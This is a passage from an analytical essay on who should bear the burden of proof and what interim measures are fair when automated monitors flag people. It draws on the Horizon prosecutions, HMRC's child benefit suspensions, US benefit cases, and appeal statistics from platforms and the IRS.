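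At a base rate of 2 percent, Sanchirico and the basic cost rule both put the burden on the university, unless its proof is unusually expensive. At 10 percent they disagree, because the basic rule puts the burden on the student unless her proof costs at least 4.4 times as much as the university's, while Sanchirico's finding does not depend on how likely the flag is to be right. Kaplow does not settle that disagreement, but gives a reason to distrust any answer based only on the probability of guilt. Kaplow and Sanchirico also have different aims. Sanchirico looks for the largest effect on conduct, while Kaplow looks for the best balance between deterring cheats and chilling honest students, which may require a different rule. None of these arguments relies on the presumption of innocence, so someone who thinks that an accused person has a right not to prove her innocence could reject the cost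 rule even where it saves the most work.

For the essay, the case for placing the burden on the university first is stronger. Placing it on the students can still be the better choice once wrongful findings count as harms, but at a base rate of 2 percent this is true only if a missed cheat does at least about three-quarters as much harm as a wrongful fail. A university that does not know its base rate, or how many honest students kept drafts, risks failing innocent people if it relies on figures that favour a burden on students. But the student holds some of the evidence, and it would be wasteful to ignore that. American courts deal with a similar problem in discrimination cases, as Hay and Spier describe. If a group of dismissed women show that their employer treated comparable men differently, the employer must then produce evidence of another reason, which it is better placed to do.

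A university could likewise present evidence beyond the flag, such as a marked difference between the flagged work and the student's supervised writing, and then ask for her drafts. If she has none, the panel would ask how many honest students in her position would have kept them. It would still clear her if the evidence as a whole didn't settle whether she had committed misconduct.

### Showing that the monitor works

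All this assumes the monitor's error rates are known, but someone has to establish them. Unlike evidence about an essay, evidence about a monitor is held almost entirely by the institution or its supplier, and one good test serves for many cases. If a test takes 1,000 hours and the university uses the result for 980 flags, that is about an hour per flag. A student running the same test would need access to the software, a large collection of essays of known origin and the full 1,000 hours. By Hay and Spier's reasoning, the institution should bear the burden of establishing the error rates at almost any base rate.

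English criminal law once required the party relying on a computer-produced document to show two things before it could be admitted, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault did not affect the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Since 2000, courts have instead presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

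The ministry says that a defendant who can show that the software "may not have been functioning correctly" shifts the burden back to the party relying on it. The Post Office prosecutions showed how hard it can be to meet even this seemingly low standard.

Sub-postmasters run local post office branches, and from the late 1990s they kept their accounts on Fujitsu's Horizon system. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated the money as missing. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon's introduction in 1996. The yearly average rose from about 8 to more than 50. This increase could mean that Horizon was catching thieves who had previously gone undetected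 or that it was producing errors, and the presumption favoured the first explanation.

A High Court case later proved that Horizon's errors had caused "phantom losses", as Computer Weekly reports, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an act quashing the convictions. In theory, the prosecution had always had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But when Horizon's figure was the only sign of a theft, presuming that the figure was right came close to presuming the theft. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

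The sub-postmasters could not easily rebut the presumption. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists the obstacles: reluctant disclosure, high costs, a lack of technical knowledge among defendants and judges, and an unwillingness to question computer evidence. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* adds that anyone without access to the system is unlikely to have the evidence needed for a rebuttal. Fujitsu held detailed records of each branch's transactions, but the High Court judge observed that the Post Office had often not obtained them, possibly because Fujitsu charged for them. Prosecutors have less reason to pay for evidence that might rebut a presumption in their favour.

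Had the Post Office disclosed what it and Fujitsu knew about Horizon's faults, many defendants could have shown that the system might have been wrong. One can therefore argue that the fault lay in disclosure rather than in the presumption, but a rule that works only if the accuser volunteers evidence against its own case protects defendants poorly. The same difficulty limits Sanchirico's principle. Maintaining a monitor is part of the institution's conduct, so the principle might seem to require the flagged party to prove that the monitor was poorly maintained, even though that party is least able to find out.

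Reform has moved slowly. The ministry asked for evidence in January 2025 and proposed to distinguish material that software generates from material that a device merely records, such as a text message or a photograph. Its examples of generated material include Horizon and "automated fraud or plagiarism detection software". The inquiry covered only criminal courts, so it would not directly change a university's procedure.

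In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing section 69 back, then withdrew the amendment. In March she offered a milder version, recorded by Parallel Parliament. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, cited a minister's letter saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He observed that criminal courts in both countries were still functioning. Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest a fault without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, because the government preferred to act through court rules.

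The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. The draft is narrower than either amendment because its purpose, according to the committee's agenda, is to encourage compliance with conditions for admissibility already in statute. The amending rules that the committee made in June, most of which took effect on 5 October 2026, do not include the draft and leave the presumption in place.

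The committee's worry about cost is reasonable for breathalysers and speed cameras, because courts see them constantly and defendants seldom have grounds to doubt them. It is less reasonable for an institution that uses one monitor on thousands of people, because it can test the monitor once and reuse the result.

For an AI detector, however, even proof that the software was working would not show that a flagged essay was dishonest. Horizon was supposed to record what had happened in a branch, so a phantom loss meant that something had gone wrong. A detector can flag an honest essay while working exactly as designed, and a university could still satisfy the old section 69 every time that happened.

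A panel needs to know how often the detector errs on writing like the student's. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the ministry, argued that developers and prosecutors should have to prove that software is reliable, and that prosecutors should acknowledge the errors of probabilistic technology as evidence in the defendant's favour. A proposed American rule of evidence, Rule 707, would impose a similar burden: the party offering AI output would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied, according to the National Law Review. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reviewed the proposal on 7 May 2026, after public comment closed in February.

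Without waiting for either country's courts, a university could publish its test results, name the version of the detector it used and say which kinds of writing the tests covered. A flagged student would then only have to point out a gap in the tests, for instance that they included no essay as short as hers. The university would have to fill that gap or stop relying on the flag.

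## Acting before or after the flagged person is heard

Rules of proof apply only when someone decides the case. Until then, sometimes for months, the flagged party is subject to the institution's interim arrangement. Two benefits agencies could ask a claimant for the same documents and judge them by the same standard, but a false flag would harm her far more at an agency that stops her payments on the day of the flag than at one that keeps paying until it decides.

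Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a woman who receives £45 a week from an agency, and collecting her documents and getting an answer takes eight weeks. If the agency keeps paying her during that time, she loses the time she spends on the paperwork. If it stops paying before it hears from her, she also has to manage without £360, which she gets back only if she wins.

Timing also determines who gains from delay. An agency that keeps paying until it has heard the claimant loses money every week if the flag is right, so it has a reason to decide quickly, while a claimant who no longer qualifies has a reason to stall. Once the agency has stopped paying, it can delay its decision because only the claimant loses money by waiting.

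The default outcome (what happens if nobody does anything further) can matter even more. An agency that can end a claim over an unanswered letter never has to prove anything against people who miss the letter, whatever its rules say about proof.

### Two American benefit cases

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents who had lost, or were about to lose, their welfare payments. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified had to discuss it with them first. If a supervisor agreed that the aid should end, the city sent the recipient a letter giving reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could add a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped immediately. The recipient could have a full hearing, with oral evidence and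 cross-examination, only after payments stopped. If the recipient won, the city paid the money it had withheld.

The Court held that a hearing had to come before the payments stopped. People on welfare have no other resources, so stopping payments could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court added that someone who must focus on finding food is less able to challenge a welfare bureaucracy. Stopping payments can therefore make it harder to produce evidence, even if the rules on evidence stay the same. State rules limited the wait by requiring a hearing within ten working days of a request and a decision within another twelve, but the Court noted that officials did not keep to these limits.

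The hearing did not have to resemble a trial, but the recipient needed notice of the reasons, a chance to speak and to question witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer. The person deciding the case had to be impartial and explain the decision.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), by contrast, allowed disability benefits to be stopped before an oral hearing. Eldridge had received these benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health and obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote to him that it had provisionally concluded his disability was over, gave its reasons, and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that the agency already had enough evidence to show he was disabled. The agency disagreed, and his payments stopped. He could have had an oral hearing later, with back pay if he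 won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one beforehand.

To decide the question, the Court weighed three factors:

1. what the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

On each factor the Court found less reason for a prior hearing than in *Goldberg*. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so wrongly stopping them would probably do less harm. The decision usually rested on medical reports, which doctors and claimants could discuss in writing. A hearing for everyone who asked would cost more than it was worth.

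The first of these points was doubtful even in Eldridge's case. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the family lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession after the payments stopped. The second point is easier to defend, and it limits what the ruling allows. Eldridge did not get his oral hearing, but he had seen the agency's reasons and answered them before it stopped his payments. Neither ruling approved stopping a benefit first and asking for evidence afterwards.

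### The child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped first and asked afterwards. American constitutional law does not bind it, but the case shows what happens when an agency does this to thousands of people. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

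Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, and claimants must normally live in the UK. HMRC relies on them to report a move abroad. It may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so a wrong payment can continue for years.

To find claimants who had left the country, HMRC had the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, compare HMRC's claimants with airline passenger records. The comparison flagged anyone who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. It used data matching rather than a classifier trained on past cases. HMRC told the National Audit Office that HMRC staff, not software, decided whether to open an enquiry, suspend a payment or end a claim.

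The false positives came from gaps in the records. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a person who cancelled a trip looked the same as one who flew. The comparison covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. The same happened to people in Northern Ireland who flew from Belfast and came back through Dublin and over the land border.

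HMRC ran a pilot in 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped cases where the claimant still seemed to be working in the UK. They then opened an enquiry into each remaining case, suspended the payments immediately and asked for evidence of residence. In the pilot, HMRC also acted before hearing from claimants, and 1,411 of the 3,656 whose payments it suspended turned out to be eligible.

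For the national rollout in August 2025, HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry. Operational, analytical and policy staff agreed to the move at a workshop, and HMRC had made no senior official responsible for approving such changes. By October, HMRC had suspended 23,794 claims.

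Claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) received a 14-page form with 73 questions. In the pilot the form had five pages and 14 questions. HMRC had not tested the longer form. It could not say how many people received it, but believes most did. The questions covered the claimant's nationality, work and residence, and much the same for their partner. HMRC also asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from a family doctor, and gave claimants a month to reply. In its assessment before the rollout, HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants.

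Calls from claimants rose sharply in October, and journalists and MPs took up the issue. At the end of the month HMRC stopped opening enquiries. It ran a simplified payroll check on the suspended claims and used the results to restore 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, gave them four more weeks to respond, and backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each.

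The National Audit Office compared the outcomes of the two stages as they stood in April 2026:

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Flags investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Dropped after the payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Confirmed eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
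| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC had cleared 59 percent of the people it suspended in the rollout, and the figures changed little afterwards. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that by 27 July HMRC had found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with around 100 cases still open.

Moving the payroll check, the focus of most criticism, explains only part of the damage. If HMRC had run the check first, it might have spared about 5,300 of the eligible claimants. This estimate is rough because the later check was simpler than the pilot's. About 8,800 others would still have lost their payments because HMRC's procedure was to suspend payments before asking claimants.

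HMRC changed that procedure when it restarted the checks in March 2026. It now gives claimants at least a month to answer before it suspends payments, and those who do not answer get another month after the suspension before it decides. It asks for two kinds of evidence, tickets and bank statements, instead of four, and since April claimants have been able to send documents online. HMRC again checks payroll records at the start, its travel data now covers ferries and trains, and it no longer pursues Northern Ireland residents because of a trip to Ireland.

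### Comparing the pilot with the rollout

In the pilot, 54 percent of flags led to a finding of ineligibility, compared with 38 percent in the rollout. Moving the payroll check does not by itself explain this gap, because the National Audit Office counted the cases that the check removed in both stages.

One possible reason is that the rollout looked for absences in the previous five years, while the pilot looked for absences in the previous 12 months. HMRC had not planned the longer period and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. A longer period picks up more people who left and have since come home, and it led HMRC to question some claims for children born after the absence.

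HMRC's explanation is that telephone confirmation lowered the evidence required. If so, some people it counted as eligible in the rollout would have failed the pilot's stricter test. The simplified payroll check may have had the same effect, because HMRC says it was less robust and tended to favour the claimant.

The pilot was also too small to reveal every problem. An HMRC official told MPs that it had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. In the rollout, HMRC questioned 826 people there and found 744 (90 percent) eligible. These claimants could have learned very little about their own risk from an average error rate for the whole country.

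Early results from the new procedure look better, but they are hard to interpret because the cases that close first may not be typical. By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claimants ineligible. In the first rollout, the share of closed cases that HMRC had found ineligible rose from 8 percent at the end of December to 41 percent at the end of February.

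### What silence counted for

Much of that jump probably comes from people who never answered. In both the pilot and the first rollout, HMRC ended the claims of people who did not respond. Marks told MPs in January 2026 that about 5,600 cases were still open because the claimants had not replied to letters or calls. He described such a claimant as "deemed to have left the country" (Treasury Committee transcript, *Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026).

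HMRC later corrected the figures he gave that day, lowering the number of eligible claimants at the end of December from 17,048 to 12,800, with 10,000 cases still open. Over the next two months it closed about 9,500 of these. The number of eligible claimants rose by 900 and the number of ineligible ones by 8,600.

Neither Marks nor the National Audit Office separates people who HMRC established had left the country from people who did not answer. Their figures therefore do not show how many claimants were found ineligible only because they did not answer, though the timing suggests it could be most of them. The true share of correct flags could be higher or lower than the 39 percent of claimants HMRC found ineligible, because that group may include residents who missed a letter, and the 61 percent it cleared may include emigrants who gave a convincing account by telephone.

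Not replying to a letter is some evidence of emigration, because a letter sent to a British address may never reach someone who now lives in Spain, but residents sometimes don't reply either. *'Deeply troubling'*, an article from the Northern Irish investigative news site The Detail, describes a single parent in Yorkshire who received a letter claiming she had moved to Spain. She had no passport and had never been there, so she thought the letter was a scam and ignored it. She contacted HMRC only when her child benefit didn't arrive, and HMRC restored her payments a week later.

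Her case also supports one argument for suspending first. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal HMRC document that gives "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility" as a reason for the policy. A missing payment gets attention that a letter may not. But HMRC can get the same effect by suspending payments only for people who have ignored a first letter, as it does now, so most eligible claimants should never lose a payment.

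Under the new procedure, HMRC still counts a claimant's silence against them. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that advice groups told HMRC a month was tight when its letters can take weeks to arrive. It also reports that about 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal. During the first months of the new procedure, HMRC also phoned and texted claimants. This makes silence stronger evidence, because someone who misses a letter may still answer a call.

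Two earlier schemes used people's silence to support much more serious conclusions. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015-2019) compared people's annual income in tax records with the fortnightly income they had reported while on benefits, and asked them to explain any discrepancy. If they did not, the government could spread the annual income evenly over the year and bill them for any apparent overpayment. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and nothing in the next six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while they were unemployed and rightly claiming benefits. In a 2019 court case the government conceded that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and it later repaid more than A$700 million.

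Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system sent questionnaires to the online accounts of people who had claimed unemployment benefits, many of whom no longer checked those accounts. If they did not reply within ten days, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. The state later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the software had made without human involvement and reversed 93 percent of them.

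An agency can reasonably pause a payment when a claimant doesn't answer a letter, since the pause is easy to reverse and works as a second notice. The missing reply is weaker evidence of a debt, which depends on what the person earned or where they lived in the past, and almost no evidence of fraud, which requires intent. To make either finding, the agency should need evidence that would be sufficient even if the claimant never replied.

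### The cost of asking first

Asking first means paying some people for longer than necessary. Child benefit averages about £160 per family per month, so an extra month's payment to the 9,300 people whom HMRC found ineligible would have cost about £1.5 million. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. Each month of suspension withheld about £2.3 million from the 14,400 people who were entitled to the benefit.

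The rule given earlier for temporary measures compares the harm prevented when a flag is right with the harm done when it is wrong. Only 39 percent of those suspended were ineligible, so the rule would justify suspension only if a month's overpayment did at least about 1.5 times as much harm as a month without benefit. In the pilot, 61 percent were ineligible, which lowers the required ratio to about 0.6. HMRC repaid the eligible families, but it may never recover money from people who have moved abroad. One could therefore argue from the pilot's figures that suspending payments was better than continuing them.

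That argument leaves out the second factor in *Mathews*, the value of an extra safeguard. HMRC had an option between suspending everybody and paying everybody until the enquiry ended. By writing a month earlier, it could have cleared many eligible claimants before suspending anyone, and then suspended mainly people who had not answered or whose answers raised doubts. This would have cost at most about £1.5 million more in overpayments, some of it recoverable, plus any extra staff time.

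An institution can also choose a milder measure than full suspension:

| Interim measure | What an innocent party loses | What the institution can put right | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or request for information | Time, and perhaps some sleep | Almost everything | Little, unless the flagged party responds |
| Reduced service, such as part payment or a lower transfer limit | Some money or access | Most of it, if the review is quick | Part of the loss |
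| Full suspension | All payments or access | The missed payments, but often not the consequences of missing them | Further loss through that payment or account |

Reduced service is useful when a small loss is much easier to bear than a large one. If HMRC had paid half the benefit during its enquiries, it would have halved both the overpayments to emigrants and the amount withheld from eligible families. The hardship would probably have fallen by more than half, since a family that would miss a bill if it lost £160 in a month can often cover a loss of £80 by cutting back. But a lower transfer limit does not help much if a thief can make several transfers.

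How fully a measure can be reversed depends partly on whom it affects. Backdating a payment would fully compensate a family with savings, but HMRC could not undo an overdraft charge or a month of worry for a family without savings. Its compensation scheme paid only those who could show financial loss or distress. An institution that cannot tell these families apart should choose its interim measure based on how it would affect the poorer one.

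### When acting first is right

Waiting for the flagged person's answer is a mistake when the harm would occur before the answer could arrive. Even in *Goldberg*, the Court acknowledged that officials may sometimes act before a hearing to protect the public from harm, if the private interest at stake is less important. It cited earlier cases in which officials had seized food unfit to eat and a mislabelled vitamin product. Officials can later pay the owner for sound food seized by mistake, but they cannot undo the illness caused by bad food left on sale while they arrange a hearing.

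Warning the flagged person before acting can also allow the harm the monitor is meant to prevent. When a bank suspects that a thief has taken over an account, a message to the account holder may reach the thief, who can empty the account in minutes. Freezing the account for a few hours could save the customer from losing everything, though it would be an inconvenience if the suspicion were wrong. The customer then needs a quick way to prove their identity and get the freeze lifted.

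An institution should judge how urgent a case is by the harm that would occur in the time it takes to ask the flagged person. Marks told MPs that HMRC had to pursue the travel-data checks because child benefit fraud and error cost about £250 million a year. That loss is a good reason to look for people who have moved abroad, but it does not justify stopping payments to the people HMRC flagged a month before hearing from them. Most of the loss has causes other than people moving abroad, and delaying the stop by a month would have cost less than 1 percent of it.

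## Who appeals, and what successful appeals show

Few people appeal when an institution acts before hearing from them. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for breaching its policies, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic (2026) and Anthropic (2025) also report the numbers of bans, appeals and reversals for the two previous half-years.

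| Period | Bans | Appeals | Share of bans appealed | Reversals | Share of appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1% | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 3.6% | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 3.5% | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The last row doesn't show how many of the 11 million unappealed bans were wrong, so it can't give an error rate for all bans. Dividing reversals by bans gives 0.4 percent, which would be the error rate only if every unappealed ban was correct. Dividing reversals by appeals gives 10.6 percent, which would be the error rate only if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones.

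The success rate of appeals tripled in the latest period, while the number of bans rose almost eightfold. Anthropic gives no reason. Its monitors may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them, or more of the appeals may have come from people who had done nothing wrong.

### Platforms and tax letters

Users of online platforms in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in two years and won 30 percent of the time, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission does not say how many decisions users did not contest. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million decisions that eight large platforms recorded in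 an EU database in the second half of 2025. If users contested decisions at a steady rate, they contested about 41 million in that half-year, which would be under 7 percent of the 630 million even if all of them came from those eight platforms.

This estimate is rough because the platforms' records are poor. Trujillo and colleagues found faults in the data of all eight platforms. Pinterest recorded two decisions for each monthly user and LinkedIn about one for every 300, so the platforms may not be counting the same kinds of action. They may also count appeals differently. The web company Automattic classed 159 of 161 appeals against its handling of users' reports as invalid, according to its *Report Appeals*. A company that left invalid appeals out of its total would show a higher reversal rate than one that included them.

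People respond more often when an institution asks them a question. The US tax authority, the IRS, audits many wage earners entirely by post. An automated system selects most of these audits by comparing tax returns with records of births and child custody and then scoring the returns. The IRS usually withholds the tax credit it is auditing until the audit ends. *Tax Enforcement*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, says that between fiscal years 2017 and 2022 the IRS closed 25 to 36 percent of the audits selected by this system because the taxpayer did not respond.

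Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of those taxpayers therefore replied, compared with the 3.5 percent of banned users who appealed to Anthropic. One possible reason is that taxpayers receive a letter asking them to respond, while banned users have to start the process themselves. The difference could also come from the money at stake or the kind of people flagged, so it does not prove that asking produces more answers.

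Partnerships, like people on low incomes, sometimes leave notices unanswered. WICPA's *IRS watchdog cites resource limits, duplication in partnership audits* (2026) reports that the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships about discrepancies in their balance sheets, and 163 of them (34 percent) never replied. The IRS accepted 138 of the 320 replies it received.

### Why people stay silent

Many people who don't appeal have no grounds to. Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Of these, 19.3 million were removed automatically and 10.9 million were spam. Somebody who posts spam in bulk will probably find it easier to open another account than to appeal.

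*Content Moderation Futures* (2025), an interview study, notes that users may not realise a platform has moderated them, for instance when it shows their posts to fewer people.

Those who do notice may find that the appeal form gives them little room to explain themselves. One interviewee had heard from other creators that TikTok used to ask why they were appealing and now provides only a button. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process makes it hard for users to explain their disagreement or support it with evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. People have less reason to appeal if they can't submit a document that would clear them.

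The appeal process can also be hard to reach. Anthropic requires banned users to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and its help page warns of slow replies. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, describes the agency as hard to reach by phone and slow to answer letters in tax audits conducted by post. According to the office's follow-up to a 2021 report, only some of the calls to the IRS's audit lines reached an examiner, and the IRS turned down a proposal to give each taxpayer a single contact.

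These obstacles affect some groups more than others. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely than others to respond to its letters. According to GAO, the National Taxpayer Advocate has suggested that low-income taxpayers may fail to answer more often because they are more likely to have trouble reading, speak limited English and move house. They are also more likely to lack a bank account, which makes income and expenses harder to document. These explanations are plausible, but they come from what officials know about the groups, not from the people who did not respond. IRS officials told GAO that such people are difficult to study because they do not engage with the agency.

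An innocent person may also decide that an appeal is not worth the trouble. Suppose an appeal takes an hour, and getting the account back is worth 20 hours of effort to her. She should appeal if her chance of winning is above 5 percent. In Anthropic's figures for 2025, the average chance was about 3 percent, so a user who took that as her own chance would not appeal. Her real chance could be much better, because the average includes appeals from people who broke the rules.

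### When silence improves the statistics

The IRS judges how well it selects audits partly by the "no-change rate", the share of audits that end without changing the tax return. A low rate is supposed to show that the agency audits few honest people. But when a taxpayer whose refund is on hold does not reply, the IRS withholds the money and records a change.

Suppose the IRS audits 100 people, 30 never reply, and 20 of the 70 who do reply show that their returns were right. The official no-change rate is 20 percent, but the rate among those who replied is 29 percent. The IRS doesn't know how many of the other 30 returns were right.

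The IRS also uses past results to plan new audits. GAO warns that the agency could therefore select returns from people unlikely to answer, rather than people likely to have claimed too much. The selection appears more accurate when fewer of them reply. HMRC treated child benefit claimants who didn't reply as ineligible, which makes it similarly hard to know how often its travel data was right.

IRS officials dispute how large the distortion is. They told GAO that earlier research had not suggested that many of the taxpayers who did not respond were entitled to the main credit at issue, and that counting unanswered cases overstated the rate of wrong claims by a similar amount for Black taxpayers and for others. If so, most of the people who did not respond had claimed money they were not owed. But officials acknowledged that some eligible people were probably among them, and those people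 lost refunds without anyone examining their claims. GAO proposes calculating the rate both with and without the unanswered cases, which would take the IRS little extra work.

### Two explanations for the same appeals

How many errors an appeal count conceals depends on how willing wrongly flagged people are to appeal. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, then:

wrongful bans = reversals / share of wrongly banned users who appeal

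We know the number of reversals but not the share on the right. Either of these two invented situations would produce Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026.

| | Few wrongful bans | Many wrongful bans |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly banned users | 60,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Of these, users who appeal and win | 42,000 (70%) | 42,000 (3.5%) |
| Rightly banned users who appeal and lose | 356,000 (3.1%) | 356,000 (3.5%) |
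| Share of all bans that are wrong | 0.5% | 10.5% |

In the first situation, most innocent users appeal, and nearly all the users who don't appeal broke the rules. In the second, innocent users appeal no more often than guilty ones, so the error rate is about the same among users who appealed and users who didn't. The first seems closer to common sense, since an innocent person has more hope of winning. But the obstacles to appealing also affect innocent people, and a determined spammer with a thousand accounts may appeal every ban. If innocent users were less likely to appeal than guilty ones, the error rate among users who didn't appeal would be higher than in either column. To find out which is true, someone would have to check bans that nobody appealed.

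Figures for Facebook show that the share of removals found wrong on appeal can be far higher than the overall error rate. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten of Meta's removals that quarter were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that hears users' disputes with platforms, disagreed with 55 percent of the Facebook removals it examined (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Both figures could be right, because people bring the Centre their better cases. The Centre may also read Meta's rules differently from Meta's own staff, and its figure covers a different period and only EU users. Treating 55 percent as Facebook's general error rate would therefore be a serious mistake.

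### A minimum that does not depend on who appeals

Successful appeals can set a minimum for the number of errors, though they are a poor estimate of the total. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) work out this minimum for automated removals in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. All three work at Meta, and their paper does not test the theory on real records.

Let D be the number of automated removals in some group, such as one platform's removals for hate speech in German in March. Let R be the number of those that the platform reversed after an appeal, and F the number that were wrong by the platform's own rules. If each reversal corrects a real mistake, the reversed removals are a subset of the wrong ones, so:

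F ≥ R

Some reversals do not correct a real mistake. A reviewer may slip, or restore a post as a goodwill gesture. If ε is the share of reversals like these, the inequality becomes:

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

R is a minimum for F no matter who appeals. If only articulate, well-rested people with good internet connections appeal, R will be far below F, but that selection cannot push R above F. Appellants would need to resemble everyone else only if R were used to estimate the error rate rather than to set a minimum.

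The result becomes useful when a platform has declared an error budget, b, which is the largest share of wrong removals it is prepared to accept. The platform has missed its target if:

(1 − ε) × R / D > b

In the paper's example, a platform makes one million removals, reverses 47,000 of them on appeal, and has an error budget of 3 percent. The budget allows 30,000 wrong removals, but the platform has already conceded 47,000. To claim that it stayed within the budget, it would have to show that at least 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2 percent, were mistaken. That would mean admitting that its appeal reviewers were wrong more than a third of the time when they sided with a user.

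There is no need to wait for late appeals either, because further reversals can only raise the minimum. In the example, the platform exceeds its budget once about 64 percent of the eventual reversals have arrived.

### What the minimum assumes

Each reversal must belong to one of the D removals and be counted only once. When the test appears to show a missed target, Agarwal and colleagues consider a mismatch between the two counts the most likely explanation. For example, a platform's log of restored posts might include posts it restored in bulk after fixing a faulty classifier, or posts that another monitor had removed.

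The reviewer must also have judged the same evidence under the same rules and with the same strictness as the original decision. If a platform restores posts whenever its reviewers are in doubt, a reversal does not show that the first decision was wrong. A reversal also does not count if the user won by supplying new evidence. That condition suits the paper's purpose of testing whether a system applies its rules correctly to the evidence it has, but it is too strict for counting how many innocent people were punished. If Nadia's drafts cleared her, the flag was a false positive, even though the detector did not have the drafts.

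Finally, the platform must have set its error budget in advance and meant it to apply to this group of removals. If the budget was a long-run average or an aspiration, one bad month would not necessarily violate it.

The test can show that a platform exceeded its error budget, but not that it stayed within it. If the platform in the example had reversed only 10,000 removals, it might have made 10,000 mistakes or 200,000. It could also lower R by rejecting good appeals, which would improve its record while treating users worse. And if users could appeal only 2 percent of removals, reversals could never exceed a 3 percent budget, however bad the decisions were. Agarwal and colleagues would report such a result as uninformative, so that nobody mistakes it for evidence that the platform stayed within its budget.

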